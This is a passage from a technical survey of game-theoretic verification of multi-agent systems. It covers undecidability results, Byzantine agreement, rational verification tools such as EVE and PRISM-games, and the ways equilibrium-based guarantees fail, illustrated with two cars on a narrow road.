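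When the head moves left, the agents swap roles. If the machine halts, agent 1 has no move to name, and the system enters an error state. The pair therefore succeeds exactly when the machine never halts.

Agent 3 only chooses where a run stops, so this works even if it is neither hostile nor clever. Agents 1 and 2 follow ordinary strategies, in which each computes what the machine does and acts accordingly. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the difficulty comes from the way the two agents' observations overlap.

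Vester's version of the proof works like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Agent 3 can ask each of the teammates, agents 1 and 2, at most once to recite the contents of the machine's tape. If it asks both in the same round, their answers must match. If it asks agent 2 one round after agent 1, agent 2's answer must be one machine step later. If it asks after the first round, the answer must be the starting position. Neither teammate knows when the other has to answer, so they can be sure of passing only if both recite the machine's true history. With finite memory, they can do this only if the machine eventually repeats itself, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it does.

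Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner had found the same obstacle in 1990, in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*. Distributed synthesis means automatically constructing a program for each of several processes from a specification and a plan of which process reads which inputs. They proved that this is undecidable even for two processes that read separate inputs and don't communicate.

Dima and Ţiplea's construction would fail if agents 1 and 2 pooled their signals. Together they would have counted five and four signals at the fifth cell, five and five at the separator, and six and five at the sixth cell, so they could tell all three apart. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) lists coalitions whose members all have the same information as one of the known decidable cases, whether they observe the same things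 or share what they observe. A single controller that receives every observation also has all this information, which matters for Varga's case for central control.

The problem is also decidable without full sharing if the agents can be ranked so that each one observes at least as much as those below it. This is called hierarchical observation, and it lets a higher agent work out everything a lower one knows. Two drones whose cameras point in different directions can't be ranked this way unless one sends its pictures to the other. Berthon and colleagues prove that the result covers all of ATL* and still holds if the ranking changes during a run or disappears for a while.

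### Finding a strategy and checking one

The undecidability results are about whether suitable strategies exist. Checking proposed strategies with finite memory is decidable, even when the agents see different things. As Vester describes, the verifier treats the strategies like known programs, combines them with the system into one finite model, and leaves the other agents free to do anything.

For the two cars that see nothing, the verifier would combine the five states of the road with B's memory of whether the first step is over. Only one run remains, and both cars get through by the end of it.

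A program can check every strategy with one memory value, then every strategy with two, and so on. If some finite-memory strategy works, the program will eventually find one. If none does, it will run forever without reporting that. Someone judging a guarantee can therefore ask the designer for the strategies and check them. Failure to find any proves nothing unless the search covered every strategy up to a stated memory limit, and even then a strategy with more memory might work.

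### Agreement when some members do anything at all

A worst-case guarantee can assume a limit on how many agents misbehave. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport studied groups in which at most f members behave arbitrarily and the rest, a majority, run a known program. A faulty member may stay silent, lie, or tell different members different things. One member, the sender, announces a value to the others. All members that follow the program must settle on the same value, and if the sender follows it too, this must be the value it announced. The paper proves that a suitable program exists if and only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members.

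Three members cannot cope with one fault. Suppose three cars, S, P and Q, have to agree on whether a fourth may enter a junction. S announces "yes" or "no" to P and Q, who then tell each other what they heard. P hears "yes" from S, but Q reports having heard "no". If Q is lying, P must settle on "yes", because S is honest. If S instead told the two cars different things, P receives exactly the same messages. P can't tell the two situations apart, so, as in the undecidability proof, it has to act the same way in both and settles on "yes" again. By the same reasoning, Q, which heard "no" from S, settles on "no", and the two honest cars disagree.

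With a fourth member R, a majority vote is enough. P, Q and R each tell the other two what they heard from S, and each adopts the most common of the three values it now has. If S is honest and R lies, P and Q each have two true reports out of three. If S is faulty, P, Q and R faithfully pass on what they heard, so all three vote on the same list and reach the same result. For larger f, the members have to exchange reports about reports over f + 1 rounds. A group of ten can tolerate three faulty members.

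The guarantee covers anything the faulty members do, including coordinated sabotage, provided that messages arrive within a known time and the recipient knows who sent them. An attacker that can pose as many members at once could exceed any f. If members sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, smaller groups are enough, because Q can no longer invent a message from S. The proof also assumes that all non-faulty members follow the program even when it is against their interests, so protocols for groups with both selfish and faulty members need a separate analysis.

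### What one agent can secure for itself

When an agent has payoffs, the guaranteed outcome can be a minimum payoff for that agent. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002) defines an agent's safety level as the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself, and compares this with the agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

In the one-shot version of the narrow road, a car gets 2 if it passes first, 1 if it passes second, and 0 if both go or both wait. Suppose car A goes with probability 1/3. If car B waits, A gets 2 a third of the time, and if B goes, A gets 1 two thirds of the time. A averages 2/3 in either case, and no other probability guarantees a higher average.

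The game also has an equilibrium in which each car randomly decides whether to go, with a 2/3 probability of going. A's average payoff in this equilibrium is also 2/3, but if A follows it and B always goes, A's average drops to 1/3. The safety strategy guarantees A the equilibrium's average payoff whatever B does. Tennenholtz proves that the safety strategy matches the equilibrium payoff in every game with two agents and two actions each, as long as no action is always at least as good as the other, no two payoffs tie, and the best guarantee involves a random choice.

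The safety level only equals A's payoff in the worst of the three equilibria. In the other two, which involve no random choices, A gets 2 or 1. The safety level also doesn't guarantee that the road stays clear. If A goes with a probability of one third and B always goes, they block the road in a third of all cases.

The most an agent can guarantee itself may be less than its equilibrium payoff if the strategy that guarantees it involves no random choice. In one of Tennenholtz's games, an agent can guarantee 50 but gets 52 in the only equilibrium. Aiming for the extra 2 would be risky, since the agent's equilibrium strategy yields only 45 on average if the other agent always picks its second action.

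With many agents, an agent can sometimes guarantee itself a fixed share of its equilibrium payoff. For example, suppose 300 agents each send a message over one of two lines. Each agent on the fast line gets 1 divided by the number of agents using it, and each agent on the slow line gets half as much for the same number of users. In equilibrium, 200 agents use the fast line and 100 use the slow one, and each gets 1/200. An agent that picks the slow line with probability 2/3 gets about 1/225 on average in the worst case, which is 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff. The worst case is when the other agents split evenly between the lines. If they crowded onto one line to hurt this agent, it would sometimes pick the other, nearly empty line and get a high payoff.

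Tennenholtz proves that an agent can guarantee itself 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff, for any large number of agents, if the slower line is at least half as fast as the other. The share is 3/4 for two lines of any speeds. It is about 37% in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, provided that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. These results help someone who designs a single agent, but they don't guarantee that the group as a whole does well, because the equilibrium used for comparison may itself be poor.

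### The cost of pessimism

A worst-case guarantee can require behaviour that is wasteful most of the time. Brice's dam has to release water whenever the level is high, even if the next event is a drought, or a request for power that would have lowered the level anyway. This is reasonable for a dam, since a flood does far more harm than losing some water, and the weather doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

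Other drivers are different. A car that must never be part of a collision, whatever other drivers do, is safest off the road. On the narrow road, A can't guarantee its own passage because B might go at the same time. B would be stuck too and would gain nothing, but an ATL check treats this behaviour like any other. Brice makes a related point about an electricity grid, where consumers, power companies and the grid operator have different but not directly opposed interests. A model that merges them into one opponent leaves out their reasons to keep the grid running.

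## Guaranteeing an outcome when the other agents pursue their own goals

Rational verification starts from a stated goal for each agent, such as car B's goal of getting through the narrow road. It then checks the property only on runs that the agents could produce in a Nash equilibrium.

Each agent's goal is usually a temporal-logic formula, such as "A eventually passes". In the standard version, an agent prefers every run that meets its goal to every run that doesn't, and has no other preferences. A choice of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent that fails to meet its goal could meet it by changing only its own strategy.

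Researchers distinguish between checking whether a property holds in some equilibrium (E-Nash) and whether it holds in every equilibrium (A-Nash). A positive answer to E-Nash is useful to a designer who can recommend strategies to the agents, because no agent gains by departing from the recommendation alone. Only a positive answer to A-Nash guarantees the property whichever equilibrium the agents reach. The same algorithm can answer both questions, since a property holds in every equilibrium exactly when no equilibrium violates it. If a system has no equilibrium, every property passes the A-Nash check trivially, so anyone judging such a guarantee should also ask for an example of an equilibrium.

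*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) illustrates "some equilibrium" with two robots on a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles. Each robot wants to reach the opposite corner and must move at every step. The designer wants an equilibrium in which both arrive and never collide. In one layout, each robot has two free squares where it can move back and forth while the other passes, and a safe equilibrium exists. In another, only one robot has two such squares, and there is no safe equilibrium.

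### Why both cars pass

Suppose that each car's goal is to pass eventually, and that neither strategy involves random choices. The two strategies then determine a single run. If this run doesn't get both cars through, one of three things happens in it:

- The cars go at the same step and block the road. If A had waited at that step, B would have passed alone and A could have followed.
- Both cars wait forever. Since B's strategy is to wait at the first step, A could pass by going then.
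- One car passes and the other waits forever, although it could go.

In each case, a car that fails to pass could have passed by changing only its own strategy, so the strategies were not an equilibrium. Both cars therefore pass in every equilibrium without random choices, and the road is never blocked. Such equilibria exist. In one, A goes at once and B goes once A is through.

If each car's goal is only to pass eventually, "both cars pass within ten steps" holds in some equilibria but not in all. For example, both cars could wait for a million steps before A goes and then B. Both reach their goals, so neither has anything to gain by changing. If each car's goal is instead to pass within ten steps, both do so in every equilibrium. If A would go at one of the first nine steps while B waits, B can wait and follow in time. If A would wait through all nine steps as long as B does, B can pass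 by going at the first step. The same reasoning applies to A. A modeller who writes "eventually" for drivers who are in a hurry therefore gets a weaker guarantee than the drivers' real goals would support.

### How the check works

There are infinitely many strategies, so a program can't check them one by one. The method that Gutierrez and colleagues use avoids this by looking for runs instead. An agent that reaches its goal has no reason to deviate. An agent that misses its goal has no reason to deviate either, provided that the others could stop it wherever it did so. This leads to four steps:

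1. Guess which agents reach their goals.
2. For each of the other agents, compute the states from which the rest of the group can jointly prevent it from reaching its goal.
3. Delete all other states from the model. Also delete every joint action from which one of these agents could escape to a deleted state by changing only its own action.
4. In what remains, look for a run that has the property and in which all the agents from step 1 reach their goals.

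Step 2 is the worst-case computation that ATL uses, with the rest of the group as the coalition. If step 4 finds a run, the program can turn it into an equilibrium in which all agents follow the run, and if one departs from it, the others switch to the strategies that stop that agent. If step 4 fails, the program tries another guess. If every guess fails, no equilibrium has the property. There are 2ⁿ guesses for n agents, which means four for the two cars and about a million for 20 agents.

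To check whether both cars pass in every equilibrium, the program looks for an equilibrium in which at least one doesn't. Suppose it guesses that only A passes. A can prevent B from passing only from the state "blocked", so step 3 deletes "facing". Every run starts in "facing", so this guess fails. The guesses that only B passes and that neither passes fail for the same reason. No other outcome would violate the property, so it holds in every equilibrium.

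An equilibrium guarantee can fail if the group includes an agent that can stop others, even if that agent is indifferent to the outcome. Suppose a gatekeeper controls a gate in front of A and doesn't care whether it is open. In one equilibrium, the gate stays shut forever, because A cannot reach its goal by changing only its own behavior and the gatekeeper gains nothing by opening the gate. "Both cars pass" is still true in some equilibria, but no longer in all of them.

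A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one agent acting alone. Agents that can make binding agreements might also deviate as a group. Abate and colleagues describe checks for this case based on the core. An outcome is in the core if no group of agents can deviate from it in a way that benefits every member of the group, whatever the other agents do. With temporal-logic goals, these checks are as hard in the worst case as those for Nash equilibria. But the core is never empty in these games, so a property cannot pass just because there are no outcomes to check.

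### When the designer controls one of the agents

A carmaker knows its own car's program and may assume that the other drivers are rational. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2024) studies this situation. One agent, the leader, announces its strategy in advance and cannot change it. The others respond with strategies that form an equilibrium among themselves. Each agent wants to reach a target while minimizing a quantity such as travel time. The verifier checks whether, in every such response, the leader reaches its target with that quantity within a set limit.

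On the narrow road, suppose A's maker announces that A is programmed to go at once. A driver of B who wants to pass has to wait one step, so A gets through first and B follows. The same program fails a worst-case check because B might go too. The result depends on B's driver knowing the program and believing the announcement. It also requires a single leader, because if both makers announced "go at once", the cars would block the road.

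Bruyère and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-complete, so whenever the guarantee fails, there is short evidence of the failure that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding a good strategy to announce is harder. With a single follower, the problem is NP-complete. With two or more followers, it takes at least exponential time in the worst case, and Bruyère and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can solve it. If the costs can be negative as well as positive, no algorithm can solve it.

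### How the difficulty depends on the goals

With temporal-logic goals and a model that lists every state, the worst-case running time of the four-step method is polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. The goals' length matters so much because the program translates each goal into an automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state and tracks progress toward the goal. This automaton can be enormous for a long formula, but a goal such as "eventually pass" needs an automaton with only two states, one for "not yet" and one for "done".

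No algorithm can avoid the doubly exponential worst case. Abate and colleagues trace it to the problem of finding a strategy that achieves a goal whatever the other side does, which Pnueli and Rosner had already shown to be this hard. If two agents have exactly opposite goals, then in any equilibrium where the first succeeds, the second fails and cannot change this by switching strategies. The first agent's strategy therefore succeeds whatever the second does, so a program that can determine whether such an equilibrium exists also solves the older problem.

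Restricting the agents' goals makes verification much easier. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) consider recurrence goals of the form "if these conditions keep recurring forever, then those do too". For example, a delivery robot must keep reaching the depot as long as the road to it keeps becoming clear. They also consider agents that want the highest long-run average payoff. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a property holds in some equilibrium, combining their results with those reported by Abate and colleagues and by Brice.

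| What the agents want | Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any temporal-logic goal | Any temporal-logic formula | Doubly exponential time |
| A simple condition to hold at every step | Any temporal-logic formula | Polynomial memory |
| A recurrence goal | Any temporal-logic formula | Polynomial memory |
| A recurrence goal | A recurrence formula | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
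| A high average payoff | Any temporal-logic formula | Polynomial memory |
| A high average payoff | A recurrence formula | NP-complete |
| Never to run out of energy | A given agent fails | Undecidable |

A check that needs only polynomial memory may still take exponential time, as can ordinary model checking of temporal-logic formulas. For these restricted goals, adding equilibria does not move the problem into a higher complexity class.

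With average payoffs, agents no longer simply succeed or fail, so the method instead guesses an upper limit on the average payoff each agent could secure by deviating. This limit assumes that all the others respond to the deviation by trying to keep the agent's payoff low. The method deletes every joint action that would let an agent exceed its limit by deviating. It then looks for a run that has the property and gives each agent at least its limit.

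For the energy goals in the last row, which look just as simple, Brice proves that no algorithm can decide whether a given agent wins in every equilibrium. Each agent has a store of energy that rises and falls by fixed amounts during the game, and the agent wins if the store never runs out.

The proof uses a simple computer whose memory is two counters. Its programs can add one to a counter, or test whether a counter is zero and subtract one if it isn't. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. For each program, Brice builds a game with five agents. Two agents track each counter, and each agent's energy always equals the value of its counter. The fifth agent, called Witness, makes no choices and loses exactly when the game reaches the program's final state.

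At each test, one of the counter's two agents chooses which branch the game takes:

- If it takes the "not zero" branch when the counter is zero, it has to pay one unit of energy that it doesn't have, and it loses. It would have done better to stay at the start of the game, where it can circle forever at no cost.
- If it takes the "zero" branch when the counter is not zero, its partner has enough energy left to pay for an exit. The partner would otherwise lose when the program halts, so it gains by leaving.

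In any equilibrium where Witness loses, neither kind of cheating can occur, so the agents run the program correctly until it halts. Such an equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the program halts.

The construction needs batteries with unlimited capacity because the counters can grow without limit. If every battery has a fixed capacity, the game has finitely many states and the four-step method applies. Even with unlimited capacity, a search can find violations. Brice proves that if a given agent loses in some equilibrium, it also loses in one whose strategies need only finite memory, so a program that tries larger and larger strategies will eventually find such an equilibrium.

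When payoffs lose value with time, so that a payoff of 1 tomorrow is worth, for example, only 0.9 today, deciding what can happen in equilibrium is at least as hard as a number problem that was still unsolved when Brice wrote. The problem is to decide whether some endless sequence made up of two given numbers has a discounted sum of exactly a given value.

All these results assume that every agent sees the whole state. Abate and colleagues report that when agents have temporal-logic goals and see only part of the state, the problem is undecidable for three or more agents and still takes doubly exponential time for two.

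### EVE and two other tools

EVE, short for Equilibrium Verification Environment, carries out the four-step method. It takes as input each agent's possible actions and temporal-logic goal. It can answer both equilibrium questions and produce the strategies that make up an equilibrium. In the 2020 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues compared it with two earlier tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory.

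In one case study, several servers hold copies of the same data. At each step, a server either serves clients or "gossips", meaning it exchanges updates with other servers. A server that is serving can start to gossip at any time. If at least two servers gossip at the same step, they go back to serving at the next one. Each server's goal is to gossip again and again. The table shows how many seconds each tool needed to check that, in every equilibrium, at least one server keeps returning to serve clients.

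| Servers | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.26 | 27.85 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.41 | 548.82 | 3,272.57 |
| 5 | 32 | 25.77 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| 6 | 64 | 336.42 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| 7 | 128 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

The property doesn't depend on the servers' goals. If all servers gossip at one step, the rules send them all back to their clients at the next, so an ordinary model checker could have proved the property for every run. Gutierrez and colleagues say they chose their case studies only to measure performance.

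These models are very small. EVE ran out of time at 128 joint states, whereas the model checker that Dixon and colleagues used on robot swarms handled 2.8 billion. EVE did better on a protocol in which processes vote on who may use shared data, because the model has only one more state than it has processes. With eight processes, EVE took about 12 minutes to answer the "every equilibrium" question. PRALINE took 26 minutes with five processes and ran out of time with six.

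The comparison is somewhat unfair to PRALINE and MCMAS, which can test only whether an equilibrium exists. To make them answer the other questions, the team added two agents to each game. Each picks heads or tails, and both are content if the property holds. If it fails, one wants the picks to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always gains by switching. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one in which the property holds. The extra agents make the game larger, but EVE was also faster when all three tools only had to test whether an equilibrium exists. For seven servers, EVE took 203 seconds and PRALINE took 5,156, while MCMAS took 761 seconds for four.

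The tools can also give different answers for the same game. On one family of games with three agents, EVE found an equilibrium, while PRALINE reported that there was none, and so did MCMAS on the games small enough for it to finish. All of these results were correct, because the tools allow different kinds of strategy. In EVE, a strategy can depend on the actions the agents have taken, so an agent can tell who deviated and therefore whom to stop. In the other two tools, a strategy can depend only on the states the agents have passed through. This difference affects guarantees, because when a tool finds no equilibrium, every property trivially holds in "every equilibrium". Anyone who relies on such a result needs to know what the agents in the tool's model can observe and remember.

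As the theory predicts, EVE spends most of its time translating goals and properties and building the combined game. Finding an equilibrium in that game is comparatively fast. One experiment used the property that two robots never share a square, on grids of up to 10 × 10 squares. The running time jumped whenever the coordinates needed another binary digit, because the automaton for this property compares the two positions digit by digit.

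### Systems with chance

Unlike EVE, PRISM-games can represent messages that get lost or sensors that fail at random. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, extended it to games in which agents act simultaneously and chance also affects what happens next. An agent's payoff can be the probability of an event or an expected amount, such as the energy a robot uses to finish its task.

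The tool looks for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff or the lowest total cost. In a small example about a hunt, one hunter gets 6 and a coalition of two others gets 9 if everyone cooperates. If nobody does, the hunter gets 2 and the coalition gets 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the search selects cooperation because its total is 15 instead of 6. A good result therefore shows that at least one equilibrium has a good outcome, but the agents may still settle on another equilibrium.

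A small version of slotted ALOHA, a protocol for sharing a radio channel, shows how such a calculation works. The protocol divides time into slots, and in each slot every user decides whether to send. If two users send in the same slot, both transmissions fail. Suppose users A and B have one packet each and only two slots. A packet sent alone arrives with probability 0.9, both users learn immediately whether it arrived, and each wants its own packet to arrive.

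The calculation starts with the last slot. If only one packet is left, its owner sends it and succeeds with probability 0.9. If both are left, at most one can arrive, and in one of the best equilibria A sends and B waits. B gains nothing by sending too, because the packets would collide.

Suppose again that A sends and B waits in the first slot. If A's packet arrives, B has the second slot to itself. If it doesn't, A tries again. A succeeds with probability 0.99 and B with 0.81, so on average 1.8 packets arrive, the most any plan can achieve in two slots. B would gain nothing by sending in the first slot, since the collision would leave both packets for the second slot, which A would then use.

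Another equilibrium is slightly worse. The users behave the same way in the first slot, but if both packets are left for the last slot, both users send and the packets collide. Neither user could do better by being the only one to wait. On average, only 1.71 packets arrive. A tool that reports 1.8 has found the best equilibrium, and a designer who wants to rely on that number has to give the users a reason to choose that equilibrium.

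PRISM-games also works backwards from the deadline, solving a one-step game in every state. The results are exact when the number of steps is fixed. Without a deadline, it repeats the calculation until the values converge, so the results are approximate. The 2020 version handles equilibria between two agents or two coalitions. According to Abate and colleagues, a later version allows more coalitions, as long as every agent's result is certain to be decided eventually.

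It looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that don't occur if everyone follows the strategies. This excludes empty threats. Suppose B chooses first on the narrow road and A sees the choice. As before, the first car to pass gets 2, the second gets 1, and both get 0 if they block the road. A's strategy is to go whatever B does, and B's is to let A go first. This is a Nash equilibrium, because B would get 0 instead of 1 by going. But if B did go, A would do better to wait, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

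Checking a proposed equilibrium is easier than finding one in deterministic systems with temporal-logic goals. If each strategy is a program with finite memory, the check needs polynomial memory. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) studied the same task for probabilistic systems that run for a fixed number of steps. Each agent wants to reach one of its target states, and the strategies may involve random choices. Checking whether the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium again needs only polynomial memory, but checking whether they form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

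Subgame-perfect equilibria are surprisingly easier to check here than Nash equilibria, even though every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. If strategies are not subgame-perfect, there is some history after which one agent gains by making a small change at that point. A program can guess the history and compare the agent's chances with and without the change. To violate a Nash equilibrium, an agent must improve its chances as measured from the start of the game. This may require changing its behaviour at many points, so the program has to work out the agent's best complete plan.

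The game to be checked can be exponentially larger than its description. Each state of the combined system records the situation, the memory of every strategy and the number of the current step, and a deadline of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write down. These games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and a program can compute one in exponential time by working backwards from the deadline. In the worst case, checking a proposed Nash equilibrium is therefore about as hard as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium from scratch. A designer who proposes strategies for such a system would do better to propose subgame-perfect ones, because subgame perfection is a stronger property and easier to check. Strategies that fail this check may still be a Nash equilibrium.

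## How a guarantee that rests on equilibrium fails

If neither car chooses at random, both cars get past the narrow road in every equilibrium. A road authority that relies on this proof can still end up with a blocked road. The cars may never reach an equilibrium, or their owners may want something the model leaves out. Such a guarantee can fail in six main ways, and a reviewer can look for each.

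### Agents that follow different equilibria

Suppose each car works out an equilibrium and plays its own part in it. Car A picks the equilibrium in which A goes and B waits, while car B picks the one in which B goes and A waits. Both go and block the road. If each car instead picks the equilibrium that favours the other, they wait for each other forever. In both cases the cars play parts from different equilibria, so the guarantee doesn't cover the result. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

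The cars can also fail when they agree on an equilibrium, if it involves random choices. In the one-shot game, the first car to pass gets 2, the second gets 1, and both get 0 if both go or both wait. If B goes with probability q, A gets an average of 2(1 − q) by going and q by waiting. A is willing to choose at random only if these averages are equal, so q = 2/3, and by the same reasoning A also goes with probability 2/3. Both cars then go with probability 4/9 and both wait with probability 1/9, so the pair fails 5/9 of the time.

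If both cars run the same program and nothing distinguishes their positions, they are equally likely to go. The only equilibrium in which that is true is this one, where each goes with probability 2/3.

Letting the cars try again after both have waited helps, but they can still block the road. If delay doesn't reduce the payoffs, then in one equilibrium each car goes with probability 1/2 at every step. Going gives a car 2 half the time, for an average of 1. Waiting gives it 1 if the other car goes, and otherwise returns it to the starting position, which is also worth 1. At each step, the cars block the road with probability 1/4, and exactly one gets through with probability 1/2. Otherwise both wait and try again, so a third of all meetings end with a blocked road.

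Two cars that meet repeatedly can move away from the random equilibrium as they learn. If A goes slightly more than two thirds of the time, B does better by waiting, and the more B waits, the more A gains by going. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) connects this kind of instability with waste. In one of its examples, a random equilibrium is unstable under learning and worse for everyone than some other outcome. The same is true of the two cars, which average 2/3 each but would each get at least 1 if they took turns. In a large population of interchangeable cars, however, learning leads towards the random equilibrium. If more than two thirds of the cars go, waiting is better, so fewer go. If fewer than two thirds go, going is better, so more go.

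Reviewers should therefore ask how the agents know which equilibrium to expect. A public rule that breaks the tie, such as "the car going uphill passes first", is a good answer, because a car that expects the other to obey the rule gains nothing by breaking it. Without such a rule, a stricter check is to test every combination in which each agent plays its part of some equilibrium, even if the agents follow different ones. The narrow road example fails this check.

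### When there is no equilibrium

If a game has no equilibrium, any property passes the "every equilibrium" check. An example is the heads-or-tails game in which one agent wants the two picks to match, the other wants them to differ, and neither can choose at random.

The same thing can happen when agents take turns and the verifier considers only subgame-perfect equilibria, which exclude empty threats. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, call this the "temptation of chaos". In their example, two agents repeatedly get the chance to leave a loop, and each wants the highest long-run average payoff. The following payoffs produce the problem:

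| What happens | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves the loop | 1 | 1 |
| B leaves the loop | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody ever leaves | 0 | 3 |

If B expects A to leave at its next turn, B leaves first to get 2 instead of 1. But if A expects B to leave, A waits, also to get 2 instead of 1. If A always waits, B prefers to stay in the loop forever and get 3. A then gets 0, so it would do better to leave. Whatever the two agents plan, one of them gains by changing its plan at some point, so there is no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

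A third agent, the leader, makes no choices and gets 0 in every run. The property to check is that the leader averages more than 1. This is false in every run, but it passes the check because the game has no equilibrium, and so none that violates the property.

Brice and his co-authors repair the definition by checking the responses that are as rational as possible. They find the smallest ε for which there are strategies that no agent could improve on by more than ε after any history, and they require the property to hold for all such strategies. In the example, the smallest ε is 1. In one such pair of strategies, each agent leaves as soon as it can, and A could gain 1 by waiting for B. The leader still gets 0, so the property now correctly fails.

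The repaired check is somewhat harder. For long-run average payoffs, the ordinary check is coNP-complete, while the repaired one is complete for P^NP, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time using answers to NP questions. Most of these questions narrow down ε. Among the payoff types the paper covers, the repair is needed only for long-run averages with subgame-perfect equilibria, because rational responses always exist in the other cases.

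Brice's thesis describes a related trap for programs that search for a good strategy for the leader. A leader with unlimited memory can reward another agent more the longer that agent waits to act, as long as it eventually acts. The other agent then has no best time to act, so it has no rational response and the search would count the leader's strategy as a success. Finding an example of an equilibrium protects against both traps, and the example can be easy to verify. For average payoffs, Brice and colleagues prove that a program can check in polynomial time whether given finite-memory strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

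### Equilibria that nobody reaches

Even when there is exactly one equilibrium, the agents have to get there somehow, either by calculating it or by learning from experience.

If agents can choose at random, every game with finitely many agents and actions has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one is hard. According to *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), the problem is PPAD-complete even with two agents and a small allowance for error. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but the obvious way to find it is to follow a path that may be exponentially long.

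Allowing a larger error does not make approximate equilibria easy to find in general. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and call strategies ε-approximate if no agent could gain more than ε by changing its own. Any strategies are then 1-approximate. The best known efficient algorithms reach an ε of about 0.31 for two agents and 0.5 for three. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that for every fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of agents for which no polynomial-time algorithm works in every game. This remains true if the condition only has to hold for a small fixed share of the agents.

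The proof starts from a game that is hard to solve and builds a larger one, in which the average payoff is close to 0 whatever the agents do. Unless an approximate equilibrium of the original game can be extracted from the agents' strategies, each agent could get a payoff of almost 1 by deviating. An algorithm that solves the larger game would therefore also solve the original.

The result relies on PPAD-ETH, the assumption that the basic problem of the class PPAD takes nearly exponential time. Preprints from 2026 by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude present faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT as refutations of a similar assumption, ETH. Deng and colleagues point out that the speedups are too small to contradict PPAD-ETH.

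OpenAI also announced a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture in 2026. According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), the conjecture states that finding values for a circuit of simple arithmetic gates is PPAD-hard, even if the values may be slightly wrong everywhere and a fixed share of the gates may fail completely. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed that, if the conjecture is true, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies that are nearly optimal for all but a small share of the agents in a large network, even if each agent has two actions and interacts directly with only three others.

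These are worst-case results, and the equilibrium is easy to find in many games, including the narrow road. But the results undermine the general argument that intelligent agents will work out the equilibrium.

Practice does not always lead agents to an equilibrium, though economists often argue that it will. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled learning rule, meaning one where each agent knows only its own payoffs and what everyone has done so far, reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that this holds even for games with a single equilibrium. In the heads-or-tails game, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose evenly at random. If the agent that wants to match leans towards heads, the other shifts to tails, and the first follows. Under many simple rules, they circle the equilibrium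 without reaching it.

More elaborate learning rules can reach such an equilibrium in a particular game. But *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows how to construct pairs of games such that any rule that is stable near one game's random equilibrium is unstable near the other's.

In 2023, Milionis and colleagues proved that there is a game in which no rule converges to equilibrium, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. The game has two agents with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that such games are rare coincidences and that the proof uses a demanding definition of convergence. Suitable rules exist for all other two-agent games. The simplest picks one equilibrium and always moves straight towards it.

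This rule is useless in practice because one has to know the equilibrium to know the direction. Biggar and his co-authors prove that a program that could compute the direction efficiently could also find the equilibrium efficiently, by computing the direction from one starting point and searching along that line, which takes polynomial time.

They conjecture that every rule that always reaches equilibrium has this problem. More exactly, they conjecture that if each step of such a rule could be computed in polynomial time, every PPAD problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm, even if the rule needed exponentially many steps to reach equilibrium. The conjecture is still open, and Biggar and colleagues show that a common style of proof probably can't settle it.

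Learning agents can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, it does at least as well on average as it would have by always choosing any one action. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) reports that when all agents learn without regret, their average behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions in which no agent would do better by committing to one action in advance.

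Over many meetings on the one-shot narrow road, such learners can fail up to 5/9 of the time in the long run, exactly as often as in the random equilibrium. A regrets not always waiting if both cars go more than twice as often as A goes alone. It regrets not always going if both wait more than half as often as B goes alone. The same limits apply to B with the roles swapped. For neither car to have regrets, there can be at most five failures for every four successes.

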